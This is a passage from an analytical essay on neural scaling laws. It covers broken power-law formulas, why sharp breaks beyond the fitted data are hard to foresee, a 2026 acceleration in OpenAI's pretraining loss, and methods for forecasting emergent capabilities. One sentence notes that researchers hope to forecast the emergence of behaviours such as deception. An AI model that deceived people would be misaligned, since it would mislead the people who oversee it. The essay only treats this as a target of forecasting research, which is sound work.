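But the equality holds only with unlimited breaks, and every fitted formula has few. With one break per component and two inputs, A1 has 7 constants, A2 has 18, A3 has 38 and UNSL has 75. The fitting procedure can choose more breaks for the smaller forms, but the paper says that the forms had equal numbers of constants only for the MNIST-1D experiment. In the main benchmark, UNSL may have won partly because it was more flexible in practice.

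The MNIST-1D comparison is therefore the most informative. With equal numbers of constants, UNSL's error was 8% lower on the fitted points and 37% lower on the held-out ones. One would expect a larger gap outside the fitted range if UNSL's structure helps it extrapolate, but this comparison covers only one small network on one dataset.

The number of constants is also a concern. The three-input language fit has about 102 constants, while its dataset has 182 measurements in total, some of them held out. The two-input vision data are more plentiful. The ImageNet task mentioned above has about 500 measurements, but these cover only 15 dataset sizes, and neighbouring points on a training curve add little independent information.

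Caballero and colleagues penalise large exponents to limit how freely the constants can vary, and use validation data to choose the penalty's strength and the number of breaks. They run each fit for 20,000 optimisation steps from each of 20 random starting points and keep the result with the lowest training error. The benchmark scores therefore depend on the penalty and the search as well as the formula. Someone with a dozen training runs could not usefully reproduce this procedure.

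Caballero and colleagues also chose the tasks and designed the three closest competitors. In *RoboJEPA*'s independent test, UNSL forecast less accurately than a one-break BNSL on both datasets. UNSL has not been compared directly with Bryant and Liu's eight-constant formula, which also has a floor, a ceiling and an overfitting term. Both formulas were tested on the repeated-text runs of Muennighoff and colleagues, with errors of 0.008 for UNSL and 0.060 for Bryant and Liu's formula. These errors are not comparable because the two papers held out different runs.

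### Structure with fewer constants

Much smaller formulas provide better evidence that structure matters. Videau and colleagues compared their six-constant formula with the five-constant standard law and the nine-constant Farseer law, whose exponents vary with model size. They fitted all three in the same way. The table gives the mean percentage error in the predicted loss on held-out runs.

| Held-out runs | Standard law | Farseer law | Skaling law |
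|---|---|---|---|
| Farseer data, larger models | 1.48 | 2.37 | 0.47 |
| Farseer data, more training tokens | 1.98 | 4.13 | 0.88 |
| Farseer data, both | 2.46 | 2.43 | 2.31 |
| Their own data, both | 5.17 | 3.98 | 0.70 |

Adding one well-placed constant helped more than adding the Farseer law's four extra constants. The advantage almost disappears in the third row, and the last row is based on only three held-out runs. Bryant and Liu, who fitted the Farseer law themselves, found that it predicted the Farseer data better than the standard law did, so its poor results here may be partly due to the fitting procedure.

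Other groups have found the same interaction between model size and data. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports that the Skaling formula extrapolated to a held-out 1.7-billion-parameter model more accurately than the standard law. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), the loss gap between small and large datasets grew with model size, whereas the standard law predicts a constant gap. That study proposes another coupled formula, with only five constants.

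An interaction can be measured only if the inputs vary separately. If every run uses the same number of tokens per parameter, N and D rise together, and the terms for model size, data and their interaction all become power laws in N with similar exponents. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) shows that such data cannot separate the three effects, and that adding an interaction term makes the fit less stable. UNSL has far more constants that can offset one another, so fitting it requires even more varied runs.

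## Breaks that lie beyond the data

More varied training runs can pin down the breaks inside the range they cover, but they may carry no information about a break outside it. This is the main objection to BNSL and UNSL as forecasting tools. In an online discussion of the BNSL paper, a reader complained that the formula gives "no predictive ability to determine when the next break will occur". Caballero replied that, with a very large number of seeds, a forecaster can foresee a wide break but not a sharp one.

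Each break has its own constants c_i, d_i and f_i, and a fit can learn them only from points where that break changes the curve. A sharp break changes the curve only near its location, so if every measurement lies well below the break, the fitted curve is the same whether or not the break exists. Holding out a validation set to choose the number of breaks doesn't help, because the validation points lie below the break too.

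Suppose that y follows x^(-0.1) up to a break of width 0.1 at x = 1,000 and x^(-0.4) beyond it, and that the largest training run is at x = 500. There, the break has lowered y by 0.003%. A forecast for x = 100,000 that continues the old line is about four times too high. If y instead followed x^(0.2) beyond the break, the curve would turn upward, and the same forecast would be about four times too low. No realistic measurement at x = 500 could tell these cases apart.

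The first premise follows from the formula. The second depends on f, and a short calculation shows how much.

### How early a break becomes visible

Take y as the excess above the limiting value. Below a break that steepens the curve, ln y falls short of the old straight line by

c·f·ln(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))

If single runs vary by 1%, the average of n runs has a standard error of 0.01/√n in ln y. The departure counts as visible once it exceeds two standard errors, which is 0.02 for one run. With c = 0.3 and f = 0.1, ln(1 + (x/d)^10) must then reach 0.02/0.03, or two thirds, so (x/d)^10 is 0.948 and x/d is 0.995. The table gives the x at which the departure becomes visible for other widths and numbers of runs, as a percentage of the break location.

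| Width f | 1 run | 100 runs | 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% | 77% | 61% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 12% | 4% |
| 1 | 7% | 0.7% | 0.07% |

The reader's complaint is therefore right for sharp breaks but too broad for wide ones. A break of width 1 can be visible in runs more than ten times smaller than the scale where it occurs. A break of width 0.1 is visible in a single run only when that run is almost at the break.

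Extra seeds also help much less when the break is sharp. While the departure is small, the value of x at which it becomes visible is proportional to n^(-f/2), so halving that value takes 2^(2/f) times as many runs. That is 4 times as many for a width of 1, 16 times for a width of 0.5, and about a million times for a width of 0.1. A larger change in exponent, c, makes the break easier to see, but multiplying c by ten has only the same effect as doing a hundred times as many runs.

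All of this assumes that the forecaster already knows the old line. In practice, its height and slope have to be estimated from the same points, and the fitted line absorbs much of the departure. Suppose the break again has width 1, and five model sizes are spaced evenly on a logarithmic axis over a hundredfold range that ends at 7% of the break location. The true departure at the largest size is 2%. After a least-squares line is fitted to the five points, the largest remaining gap is 0.5%, half the noise of a single run, and the only other trace of the break is a shift of 0.004 in the fitted exponent. Averaging 100 runs at each size reduces the noise to 0.1%, and the bend stands out. Caballero's condition about the number of seeds is therefore reasonable even for wide breaks.

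A break beyond the data is even harder to identify when it makes the curve shallower and the limiting value is unknown. M2 is a one-break curve, so the slow start of a wide break can look the same as the slow approach to a limiting value. A gentle bend also need not lead to a break. On the simulated-kitchen data in *RoboJEPA*, the BNSL fit the curve's bend with a break at more than ten trillion times the largest run's compute, but a steadily changing exponent described the curve better.

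### A warning without a forecast

Detecting the start of a break doesn't reveal where the curve will go afterwards. Well below the break, ln(1 + u) is almost equal to u, so the departure is close to

[c·f·d^(-1/f)]·x^(1/f)

Early data can determine the power 1/f, and therefore the width. They can also determine the value of the bracket, but that value depends on both c and d, so a small change in exponent at a nearby break and a large change at a distant one give almost the same early departure. The table shows four breaks of width 1 with the same bracket value.

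| Change in exponent c | Break location d | Departure in ln y at x = 70 | y at x = 100,000, relative to the old line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 333 | 0.0191 | 0.57 |
| 0.3 | 1,000 | 0.0203 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 2,000 | 0.0206 | 0.09 |
| 1.5 | 5,000 | 0.0209 | 0.01 |

The four curves differ by at most 0.2% at x = 70 but by a factor of more than 50 at x = 100,000. Someone who had detected the departure would know little more than that the curve was steepening.

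To separate c from d, the data must reach the point where the departure stops growing as a pure power of x. Under the same two-standard-error test, with c = 0.3 and with f and the bracket already known, a break of width 1 shows this second effect at 41% of the break location from one run and at 12% from 100 runs. The departure itself is visible at 7% and 0.7%. For a width of 0.1, the second effect becomes visible at 105% and 91%, so one run doesn't reveal the new slope until the data are past the break.

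The first trace of a sharp break appears later than that of a gradual one, but it locates the break more precisely. If the bracket is fixed, d is proportional to c^f, so a tenfold uncertainty about c leaves a tenfold uncertainty about the location of a break of width 1, but only 26% for a break of width 0.1.

An early departure would be enough in one special case, where the curve is a sum of two power laws. The width is then tied to the change in exponent, so learning f also gives c, and the bracket then gives d. If reversals always have this form, as Caballero and colleagues suggest, and a curve falls with exponent 0.3 before rising with exponent 0.3, the departure grows as x^0.6 and reaches 2% at about 0.15% of the break location. With a perfectly known starting line and enough seeds, a forecaster could predict both the turning point and the rise. Real studies have far less data. When Wei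 and colleagues found that PaLM's results reversed at the largest size, they had only three smaller models to extrapolate from.

The sparse-parity experiment, in which only a formula with a free width followed the whole curve, shows why this shortcut isn't general. For a break of that kind, the early departure still leaves c and d entangled. Adding inputs to the formula doesn't remove the problem either. In UNSL's multi-input breaks, N^p·D^q takes the place of x, and the departure from the first sheet is

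φ·ln(1 + (N^p·D^q/d)^(1/φ))

When φ is small, this is negligible except near the break line. A study whose runs all lie well to one side of that line gives no more warning of the break than a study with one input.

### The limit in four-digit addition

Caballero and colleagues tested how close to a break the data must come. They trained a small transformer, with one block and internal vectors of 128 numbers, to add four-digit numbers. The training sets had 144 to 1,008 examples. The curve changes from one power law to a steeper one at about 415 examples.

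A BNSL extrapolated the curve accurately only when the fitted points included training sets of at least 720 examples, about 1.7 times the break location. Since the largest training set had 1,008 examples, the successful forecast reached at most 1.4 times the largest fitted size. Even this modest forecast relied on more than 1,000 runs at every size.

To see how much of the difficulty came from noise, Caballero and colleagues then treated the fitted BNSL as the true curve, generated noiseless points from it, and fitted the formula again to the smaller points. The noiseless points represent the average of infinitely many seeds. Accurate extrapolation still required points up to at least 415, almost exactly at the break, compared with 720 when the noise was present. Both numbers are approximate because they give no numerical standard for an accurate extrapolation.

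The noiseless result reflects a limit of curve fitting rather than a lack of information in the data. The BNSL formula is analytic, so its values on any interval, however short, determine the whole curve. With exact arithmetic and a perfect search, enough noiseless points from far below the break would therefore be sufficient to recover it. Real software rounds its numbers, and its search can stop at constants that fit almost as well as the right ones.

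This distinction has little practical value for a sharp break. In the example with c = 0.3 and a width of 0.1, detecting the break at half the scale where it occurs takes about 470,000 runs at that scale, even if the forecaster knows the line before the break. The addition runs, though tiny, took up to two hours each on a GPU.

Caballero and colleagues draw three conclusions from the experiment. If a curve has a sufficiently sharp break, a perfect extrapolation requires the largest fitted point to be at least some minimum size, even with unlimited seeds. If another sharp break lies far enough beyond the fitted points, no current method can extrapolate past it. If a sharp break lies far enough below the largest fitted points, the points before the break are often useless for the forecast.

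The second of these is the critics' objection, stated by the people who proposed the formula. The last is its mirror image. Above a break, the curve differs from the new straight line by

c·f·ln(1 + (d/x)^(1/f))

which is the earlier expression with x and d exchanged. At twice the location of a break of width 0.1, the gap is again about 0.003%. The points on one side of a sharp break therefore contain almost nothing about the slope on the other side, in either direction. A long record of small runs can look like strong support for a forecast when only the few points in the last segment bear on it.

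### Structural breaks on ordinary benchmarks

Four-digit addition is an artificial task, chosen partly for its sharp break. Lourie and colleagues examined how regular scaling curves are on ordinary language benchmarks. Citing the BNSL paper, they use the term "structural break" for a curve on which the function that describes one part does not hold for the whole. They write that results at small scales cannot predict those at larger scales when there is such a break.

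Lourie and colleagues examined 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues, including the well-known tests BoolQ and HellaSwag, and found that only 18 scaled predictably. They sorted the curves of performance against loss into six types. On the predictable tasks, performance is close to linear after a simple transformation of the loss, such as exponentiation. The other types are inverse, nonmonotonic, noisy, trendless and breakthrough, in which performance plateaus and then jumps.

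The other 28 curves do not all have breaks, and the tally sorts each curve by its whole observed range. A forecaster needs to know how many of the curves that look regular among the small models change course among the larger ones. A count of irregular curves doesn't measure that, but it does show that forecasters can't safely assume regular behaviour on a benchmark.

A second comparison better shows the danger of a narrow range. Ten of the tasks also appeared in a 2025 study by Magnusson and colleagues. Lourie and colleagues evaluated 200 of that study's checkpoints, which covered five model sizes from 20 million to 1 billion parameters, five training corpora and eight stages of training. They plotted the results of both studies against loss on C4, a collection of web text, and show three tasks on which the trends differ. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the checkpoints showed no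 trend, while the models of Gadre and colleagues, which spanned a wider range of losses, visibly improved. Extrapolating from the narrower range would have predicted no improvement.

The text used to measure the loss matters too. When loss was measured on C4, models trained on C4 and on RedPajama, another large corpus, followed the same curve on HellaSwag. The two curves separated when loss was measured on code in 100 programming languages. On CoQA, a test of conversational questions, the same change reversed which corpus looked better. The loss at which a break appears therefore depends partly on the validation text, and a forecaster who changes that text may have to locate the break again.

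Lourie and colleagues used data from only those two projects, which may share biases. They describe downstream forecasts as unreliable under current practice, but say that better measurement could make them reliable, much as neural networks became easier to train.

### The acceleration in pretraining loss in 2026

Simple power laws have worked best for pretraining loss, but it too departed from its trend in 2026. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of the company's base models (language models as they are after pretraining) in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He proposed pretraining loss as a basis for safety standards that developers could share. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis from the evaluation organisation METR, the data cover 13 models from GPT-3.5 onwards, all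 tested on the same held-out material from OpenAI's own code.

They plotted the loss against release date and fitted two straight segments. The loss falls by 0.022 a year until a breakpoint in February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. Over the nine months after the breakpoint, the loss would fall by about 0.017 on the earlier line and about 0.117 on the later one.

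The choice of line greatly changes the forecast. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) summarises Pachocki as saying that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and that further transformative capabilities should follow at about 0.68 to 0.70. Reducing the loss from 0.76 to 0.70 takes less than five months at the later rate and 2.7 years at the earlier one.

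This looks like a clear case of a break beyond the data, but the horizontal axis is time. Along a scaling curve, the experimenters increase one quantity and hold their methods fixed. From one OpenAI release to the next, the size of the model, the data and the methods could all change. An unbroken power law can produce such a kink. If the loss is a + b·C^(-c), where C is compute, it falls over time at the rate

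c·(L − a)·g

where L is the current loss and g the growth rate of ln C. With L − a roughly constant, a sevenfold acceleration needs only a sevenfold rise in g. If compute had grown by 20% a year and then began to grow 3.6-fold a year, the plot against time would show the kink, while the plot against compute would show nothing.

Something like this may have happened at OpenAI, together with a change of methods. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once, along with computing power it had not yet used for pretraining. As evidence, gw cites OpenAI's Greg Brockman, who described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research. gw treats this as the default explanation, not as an established fact.

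The earlier segment was not very straight either. The summary gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, a drop that would take three and a half years at 0.022 a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss then changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The history looks more like a drop, a plateau and a second drop than like two straight lines, so the size of the acceleration depends on the fit. METR now puts it at roughly four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

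Part of the shape could come from the measurement. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the plot may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The held-out dataset is also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. The tokenization change came well before 2026, so it would distort the earlier segment more directly than the recent fall.

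Other evidence gives partial support. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's pretraining loss in December. Techkoll reports that METR sees a faster fall in 2026 there too, but a less distinct one than in OpenAI's loss, partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat. Two broad indices of model capabilities, one from Epoch and one from METR, show no corresponding break. METR's tentative explanation is that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning, which can raise benchmark scores without much change in pretraining loss.

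The episode is good evidence that a trend over time can change abruptly with little warning in the earlier points, but weak evidence that a scaling curve broke, because nobody has shown the same models' losses against compute with the methods held fixed. If gw is right, the useful warning was that the company's pretraining had stalled, and fitting a formula to the losses would not have revealed that.

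### Do the replies answer the objection?

Simpler formulas can't predict breaks beyond the data either. In the example with a break at x = 1,000, M2 fitted to points below 500 makes the same wrong forecast as BNSL. Forecasting with M2 means assuming that there is no separate break anywhere, and forecasting with a BNSL with two fitted breaks means assuming that there is no third. A forecaster who worries about unseen breaks therefore gains nothing by going back to M2, and loses the ability to describe the breaks already in the data.

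The reply is less successful at defending the larger claim that smoothly broken power laws may be the true form of neural scaling. A badly failed M2 forecast shows that the curve was not M2, but after a failed BNSL forecast, someone can add a break and keep the formula, which can follow any smooth curve given enough breaks. A plot doesn't test the claim if researchers chose the number of breaks after the large runs had finished, so they need to make forecasts with that number fixed beforehand.

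A researcher who accepts that scaling curves often break has more reason to expect another break soon than one who accepts M2. Yet the fitted curve assumes no further breaks. Error bars based only on uncertainty in the fitted constants will therefore be too narrow, and running more seeds will narrow them further without making another break less likely.

A forecast can be useful even if a later break makes it inaccurate. In the worst case, a break lies just beyond the largest fitted point. If x then grows by a factor r and the exponent changes by c, the forecast of the excess loss is wrong by a factor of at most about r^|c|. For a change of 0.3, that factor is 1.23 after a doubling, 2 after a tenfold increase and 4 after a hundredfold increase. Most of the benchmark forecasts reached only about twice the largest fitted x, where a break of this size would cause only a limited error. Some segments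 are also very long. For example, OpenAI's loss on code stayed regular over about ten orders of magnitude of compute, up to GPT-4.

How reassuring this is depends on the quantity being forecast. If the exponent changes by 3, as on a test where the error suddenly collapses, a doubling of x is enough to make the forecast wrong by a factor of eight. Caballero and colleagues most hope to anticipate such sudden changes. They suggest that better extrapolation could help forecast new capabilities, or behaviours such as deception. When the curve starts on a plateau at the level of random guessing, the forecaster already knows the line before the break, which removes one difficulty. But with a change of 3, a width of 0.1 and 1% noise, the forecaster still can't detect the break from a single run until x reaches about 77% of the break location.

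## What could reveal a break in advance

When every measured point lies well below a sharp break, the curve contains almost no information about it. Any advance evidence must come from other scaling curves, finer measurements of the same models, or knowledge of what causes the break. Some of these sources can show where the break will occur or what the slope will be after it, while others can only indicate that a break may be coming.

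### Experience with other curves

Lee and colleagues call their forecasting network NSL-PFN. It is a prior-data fitted network, a transformer trained on artificial datasets so that it can read a new set of points and immediately give probabilities for the unseen ones. They trained it on 1.6 million synthetic curves of three kinds:

- curves that fall without a break, following M4 or the version of M3 that shifts 1/x
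- curves that fall throughout but have one to three breaks at random positions
- curves that fall, rise along an S-shaped path and fall again.

The network is trained to predict the rest of each curve from the part before a cutoff. On a falling curve with breaks, the cutoff is always in the last segment, so the network's input includes every break. On a curve that reverses, the cutoff is in the rise or the final fall. The network therefore never has to predict a break after a falling stretch during training, but it often has to predict the end of a rise. Lee and colleagues chose this deliberately. They argue that almost anything could happen after a fall, and that training on such cases would make the forecasts vague and inaccurate. They expect a curve that is rising to turn down eventually.

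The table gives the average RMSLE on real curves.

| Curves | M4 | BNSL | NSL-PFN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 image-classification curves | 0.042 | 0.041 | 0.028 |
| 44 language curves | 0.025 | 0.022 | 0.019 |
| 192 language-model training curves | 0.041 | 0.100 | 0.027 |
| 16 double-descent curves | 0.091 | 0.047 | 0.034 |

About four fifths of the improvement over BNSL on images comes from Caltech101, where Caballero and colleagues attributed BNSL's poor forecasts to having too few points near or beyond a break. Training on other curves seems to help most where data are sparsest. On double descent, much of the gain comes from including rising segments in the training curves; without them, the network's error was 0.051. But including them raised its error on the language curves from 0.015 to 0.019, probably because those curves are simple and the network had learned to allow for reversals.

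The comparison also depends on how BNSL's number of breaks is chosen. Lee and colleagues had to devise their own rule because the BNSL code they received did not include one. On double descent, BNSL scored 0.047 when they validated on the last 10% of the visible points and 0.038 when they validated on the final point alone. The second method cuts NSL-PFN's advantage from 28% to 12%.

NSL-PFN also predicts a range of outcomes instead of a single curve. Lee and colleagues compared it with a Bayesian version of BNSL, which samples many plausible sets of constants. On double descent, NSL-PFN gave the true values about 3.7 times as much probability density on average as Bayesian BNSL did. Its calibration error, the mean squared gap between stated confidence and actual frequency, was 0.083, against 0.207 for Bayesian BNSL. NSL-PFN is still not well calibrated, since 0.083 corresponds to a typical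 gap of 29 percentage points.

After a rise, the network can estimate where the curve will turn and how it will fall afterwards, but it cannot predict a break that comes after a fall. When Lee and colleagues cut a double-descent curve during its first descent, for example, the network failed to predict the rise that followed. Its training contained no examples of a further break at such a point, so its probabilities there exclude that possibility.

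A forecaster could account for possible future breaks with a prior on how often they occur. Suppose that similar curves break once every five orders of magnitude on average, at random places on a logarithmic axis. The chance of at least one break is then 6% over the next doubling of x, 18% over the next tenfold increase and 45% over the next thousandfold increase. The forecaster can use this prior to decide how much to widen the error bars, but not to predict where the break will be. The rate is hard to estimate because researchers often publish curves for their unusual shapes.

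Another option is to learn from real training runs, as the network in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* does. Its training targets include every later checkpoint, so it has to predict across any breaks in those runs. Its 10%–90% range contained 77.6% of later accuracies, close to the intended 80%. But that figure is an average over all the curves, so coverage could be poor on the few that jump.

### Success rates too small for an ordinary test

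A score of zero may mean only that the test is too coarse. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, introduced a method called PassUntil, which samples answers to a question until one or two are right, with a limit of about 100,000 attempts. The number of successes divided by the number of attempts estimates the success rate, P. If the loss on each token of the answer follows a power law in the number of parameters N and tends to zero, then

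P = e^(−c·N^(−α))

with positive constants c and α. Two measurements on the apparent plateau are enough to determine both. Suppose that a model with 100 million parameters succeeds once in 10,000 attempts and one with a billion succeeds once in 100. The quantity −ln P has halved, from 9.2 to 4.6. If it halves with every further tenfold increase in size, the success rate will be 10% at 10 billion parameters, 32% at 100 billion and 56% at a trillion. Under this law, finer measurement gives both the location and the shape of the rise.

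Hu and colleagues fitted the law to models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters and predicted the success rate of a 2.4-billion-parameter model. Using a separate curve for each question, they predicted 5.987% on a set of programming problems, and the actual rate was 5.990%. Their other three forecasts were off by about 2%, 3% and 19% of the true value, so the first match was probably partly luck. The 2.4-billion-parameter model used about 2.6 times the compute of the largest fitted model. Its success rate was at most 6% on every test and about 0.3% on two of them, so the forecasts covered only the beginning of the rise.

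The law also failed on some tasks. Hu and colleagues tested eight tasks that require picking up an unusual pattern from examples. On five of them, performance improved faster than the law allows, and they call this accelerated emergence. On the other three, at least one of the smallest models had no successes in 100,000 attempts. They suggest that a model may contain several mechanisms for solving a task, and that one that improves faster with size can overtake the one that dominates in small models. A formula with two mechanisms fitted the five curves better, but Hu and colleagues did not use it to forecast.

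A second mechanism can be undetectable until shortly before it matters. In the example above, suppose another mechanism succeeds once in a billion attempts at a billion parameters, and its −ln P falls with exponent 0.9. No practical test would find it at that size. At 10 billion parameters, it would succeed 7% of the time, slightly less often than the first mechanism. At 100 billion, it would succeed 72% of the time, compared with 32% for the first. Finer measurement can remove a break created by the scoring rule, but it leaves a break in −ln P itself hidden.

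*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) points out that repeated sampling with a fixed number of samples cannot resolve success rates below one divided by that number. PassUntil is also unsuited to multiple-choice tests. Guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy, and distinguishing 25.01% from 25% by two standard errors would take about 75 million independent answers.

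A related problem is predicting how often a model will succeed if it gets more attempts. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) uses between 1 and 100 attempts per problem to predict success within 10 to 1,000 attempts. But *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that a fixed number of attempts per problem generally leaves a range of possible answers, however many problems the test contains. Suppose a model gets one attempt at each problem and solves half of them. A second attempt would raise the total to 75% if the model has a 50% chance on every problem, but would add nothing if it always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Extra attempts at the same problems can distinguish these cases.

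### Partial credit and fine-tuning

Scoring the steps of a solution can also show progress before a model gets any final answers right. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* feeds expert-written solutions to a model and records how well it predicts each token, for instance whether the expert's token is among its top five guesses. The study combines 10 such measures with 8 ways of weighting the tokens. The scores follow smooth power laws during training and forecast accuracy across an 18-fold range of compute with roughly half the error of existing methods. Predicting accuracy from a score still requires knowing how the two are related, which is hard to establish while every model's accuracy is at chance.

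Many accuracy forecasts exclude the plateau near chance. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fits its curves only to runs that score at least 5 percentage points above chance. It then predicts accuracy at up to 6.7 times more compute, with an average error below 3 points for both BNSL and a simpler power law. Because those runs have already left the plateau, they cannot show whether either formula would have predicted when accuracy would start to rise.

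Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, took on that harder problem. They found that fine-tuning on a task makes improvement begin in weaker models, and that more fine-tuning data makes it begin earlier still. Their method works backwards from this shift:

1. Take checkpoints of a small model that all score near chance when they get only a few examples in the prompt.
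2. Fine-tune each checkpoint on several different amounts of task data.
3. Fit the scores with A·max(E − L, 0) + B, where L is the pretraining loss and E is the loss at which improvement begins. Let E depend on the number of fine-tuning examples, D, as k·(log D)^γ + C.
4. Extrapolate E down to the few examples in the prompt. The result is the predicted starting point without fine-tuning.

They fitted this to checkpoints of the OpenLLaMA model with 3 billion parameters and checked the predictions on the versions with 7 and 13 billion. On all four tasks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 nats of the true loss (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural). To measure how early they could predict successfully, they removed the later checkpoints from the fit.

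| Task | Compute at which improvement began, relative to the strongest model in the earliest successful fit |
|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (grammatical acceptability) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

On GSM8K, a fit with more checkpoints than the earliest successful one narrowly failed, so a lead of 3.9 times is not dependable. The tolerance of 0.1 nats is also generous. For APPS, a difficult programming benchmark, Snell and colleagues predicted that LLaMA 2 models would begin to improve 0.15 nats beyond the 70-billion-parameter version, at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. LLaMA 2 has no larger model to test this forecast. If 0.15 nats corresponds to a 4.6-fold increase in size, 0.1 nats corresponds to a nearly threefold increase.

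The method predicts where a break begins but predicts little about the slope afterwards. Snell and colleagues chose straight segments that meet at a corner to mark the starting point clearly rather than to extrapolate beyond it. Converting the predicted loss into compute also requires a separate scaling law for pretraining loss, which could itself have a break.

They do not know why fine-tuning shifts the starting point. It might speed up a change inside the model or bring out an ability the model already has. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites evidence that fine-tuning mainly strengthens existing circuits, the groups of components that carry out a computation. If so, the early sign can appear only once a model has the necessary circuits in some form, which would limit how far in advance the method can reveal a break.

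### Lucky seeds and internal precursors

Repeating a training run with different random seeds can expose a skill that a typical run lacks. In the addition experiments of *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, a few runs began to succeed at three layers or at two attention heads per layer, sizes at which most runs still failed. The share of successful runs then grew gradually with size, even where the most common score jumped. If 5% of runs succeed at some size, 80 runs have a 98% chance of including at least one success. A rare success is a warning that larger models may learn the skill reliably, and the trend in the share of successes gives a rough idea of how large they must be. Training a large model many times takes too much compute. For language models, the study instead retrained 80 copies of an existing model, each with new random values in its final layers.

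When a skill appears during training is also random. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studied ten seeds at each of five model sizes and found that some skills appear abruptly, when a model learns the attention patterns that the task needs. An internal change may therefore signal a later change in behaviour.

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested this on induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence by copying what followed it before. Induction depends on a simpler component, the previous-token head, which passes information from each token to the next. In 30 small transformers that differed only in random seed, this component formed a median of 975 steps before induction, or about 15% of the run. The order in which the runs formed this component almost perfectly matched the order in which they acquired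 induction. The best rule based on training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of notice.

Howe then applied the forecasting rule, unchanged, to 20 new runs, ten with a wider network and ten with a different artificial language. The predicted interval contained the true time in 19 of them. But in a language where the previous-token head was useful for other reasons, the signal gave false alarms in all ten runs designed to prevent induction from forming. Combining it with an early behavioural sign removed the false alarms. These forecasts concern time within a run, not model size, and they require already knowing the skill's precursor.

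### Computing a break from its cause

When the cause of a break is a known bottleneck, its location may follow from a calculation. In the standard formula for pretraining loss, the break comes where the model-size term A·N^(−α) has shrunk to the data term B·D^(−β). With the illustrative values A = B = 400, α = 0.4 and β = 0.3, and D held at 10^12 tokens, that happens when

N^(0.4) = D^(0.3), or N = D^(0.75) = 10^9

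| N | Model-size term | Data term | Excess loss | Slope on logarithmic axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 1.592 | 0.100 | 1.693 | −0.38 |
| 10^7 | 0.634 | 0.100 | 0.734 | −0.35 |
| 10^8 | 0.252 | 0.100 | 0.353 | −0.29 |
| 10^9 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.201 | −0.20 |
| 10^10 | 0.040 | 0.100 | 0.140 | −0.11 |
| 10^11 | 0.016 | 0.100 | 0.116 | −0.05 |

A straight line through the first two points of excess loss predicts 0.026 at N = 10^11, less than a quarter of the true value. The calculation gives the break's location, its width (1/α, or 2.5) and the slope after it, which approaches zero.

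Experiments with less data can help predict a break. With only 10^8 tokens, the same formula puts the break at a million parameters, so observing it takes little compute. Experimenters can train small models on so little data that it limits their performance, measure B and β, and calculate when data will limit large models. The prediction is fairly robust to errors in β. If they know the data term at 10^9 tokens but estimate β as 0.28 instead of 0.30, the model size they predict for the break at 10^12 tokens is about 30% too low.

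Theory can sometimes predict how the location of a break in one input depends on the other input. *Asymmetric Scaling Laws from Sparse Features* (2026) puts the crossover between the data-limited and size-limited regimes at N proportional to D^(1/(α1 + 1)), where α1 describes how sparse the features in the data are. For α1 = 1, a hundred times as much data moves the crossover to a model ten times as large. In the study's model, this crossover coincides with the double-descent peak, so theory can also predict the location of the interpolation threshold. After rescaling, the loss curves for different N and D all fall on one curve, so small experiments can show the shape of the bend as well as its position.

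A similar calculation can predict when a model learns rare facts. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) mixed synthetic biographies into web text at different frequencies and found the frequency below which models of each size failed to learn them. In the study's theory, this threshold falls as a power of model size, with an exponent one greater than that of the ordinary loss curve, as expected if a model stores a fact only when doing so reduces its loss more than using the same capacity for other text. The exponent predicted from the loss curve was 1.283, and the measured exponent was 1.152. For facts a thousand times rarer, the predicted exponent implies a model about 220 times as large, and the measured one about 400 times. An error of less than a factor of two over such a long range is a good result for a break location.

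This reasoning fails when the formula leaves out a bottleneck. In the example, an experimenter can find the data term early by training a small model on less data. But if larger models are limited by something nobody has thought to vary, its term may be too small to notice in any small run. The constants also apply only to one training recipe, so changing the optimiser or data mixture can move the predicted break.

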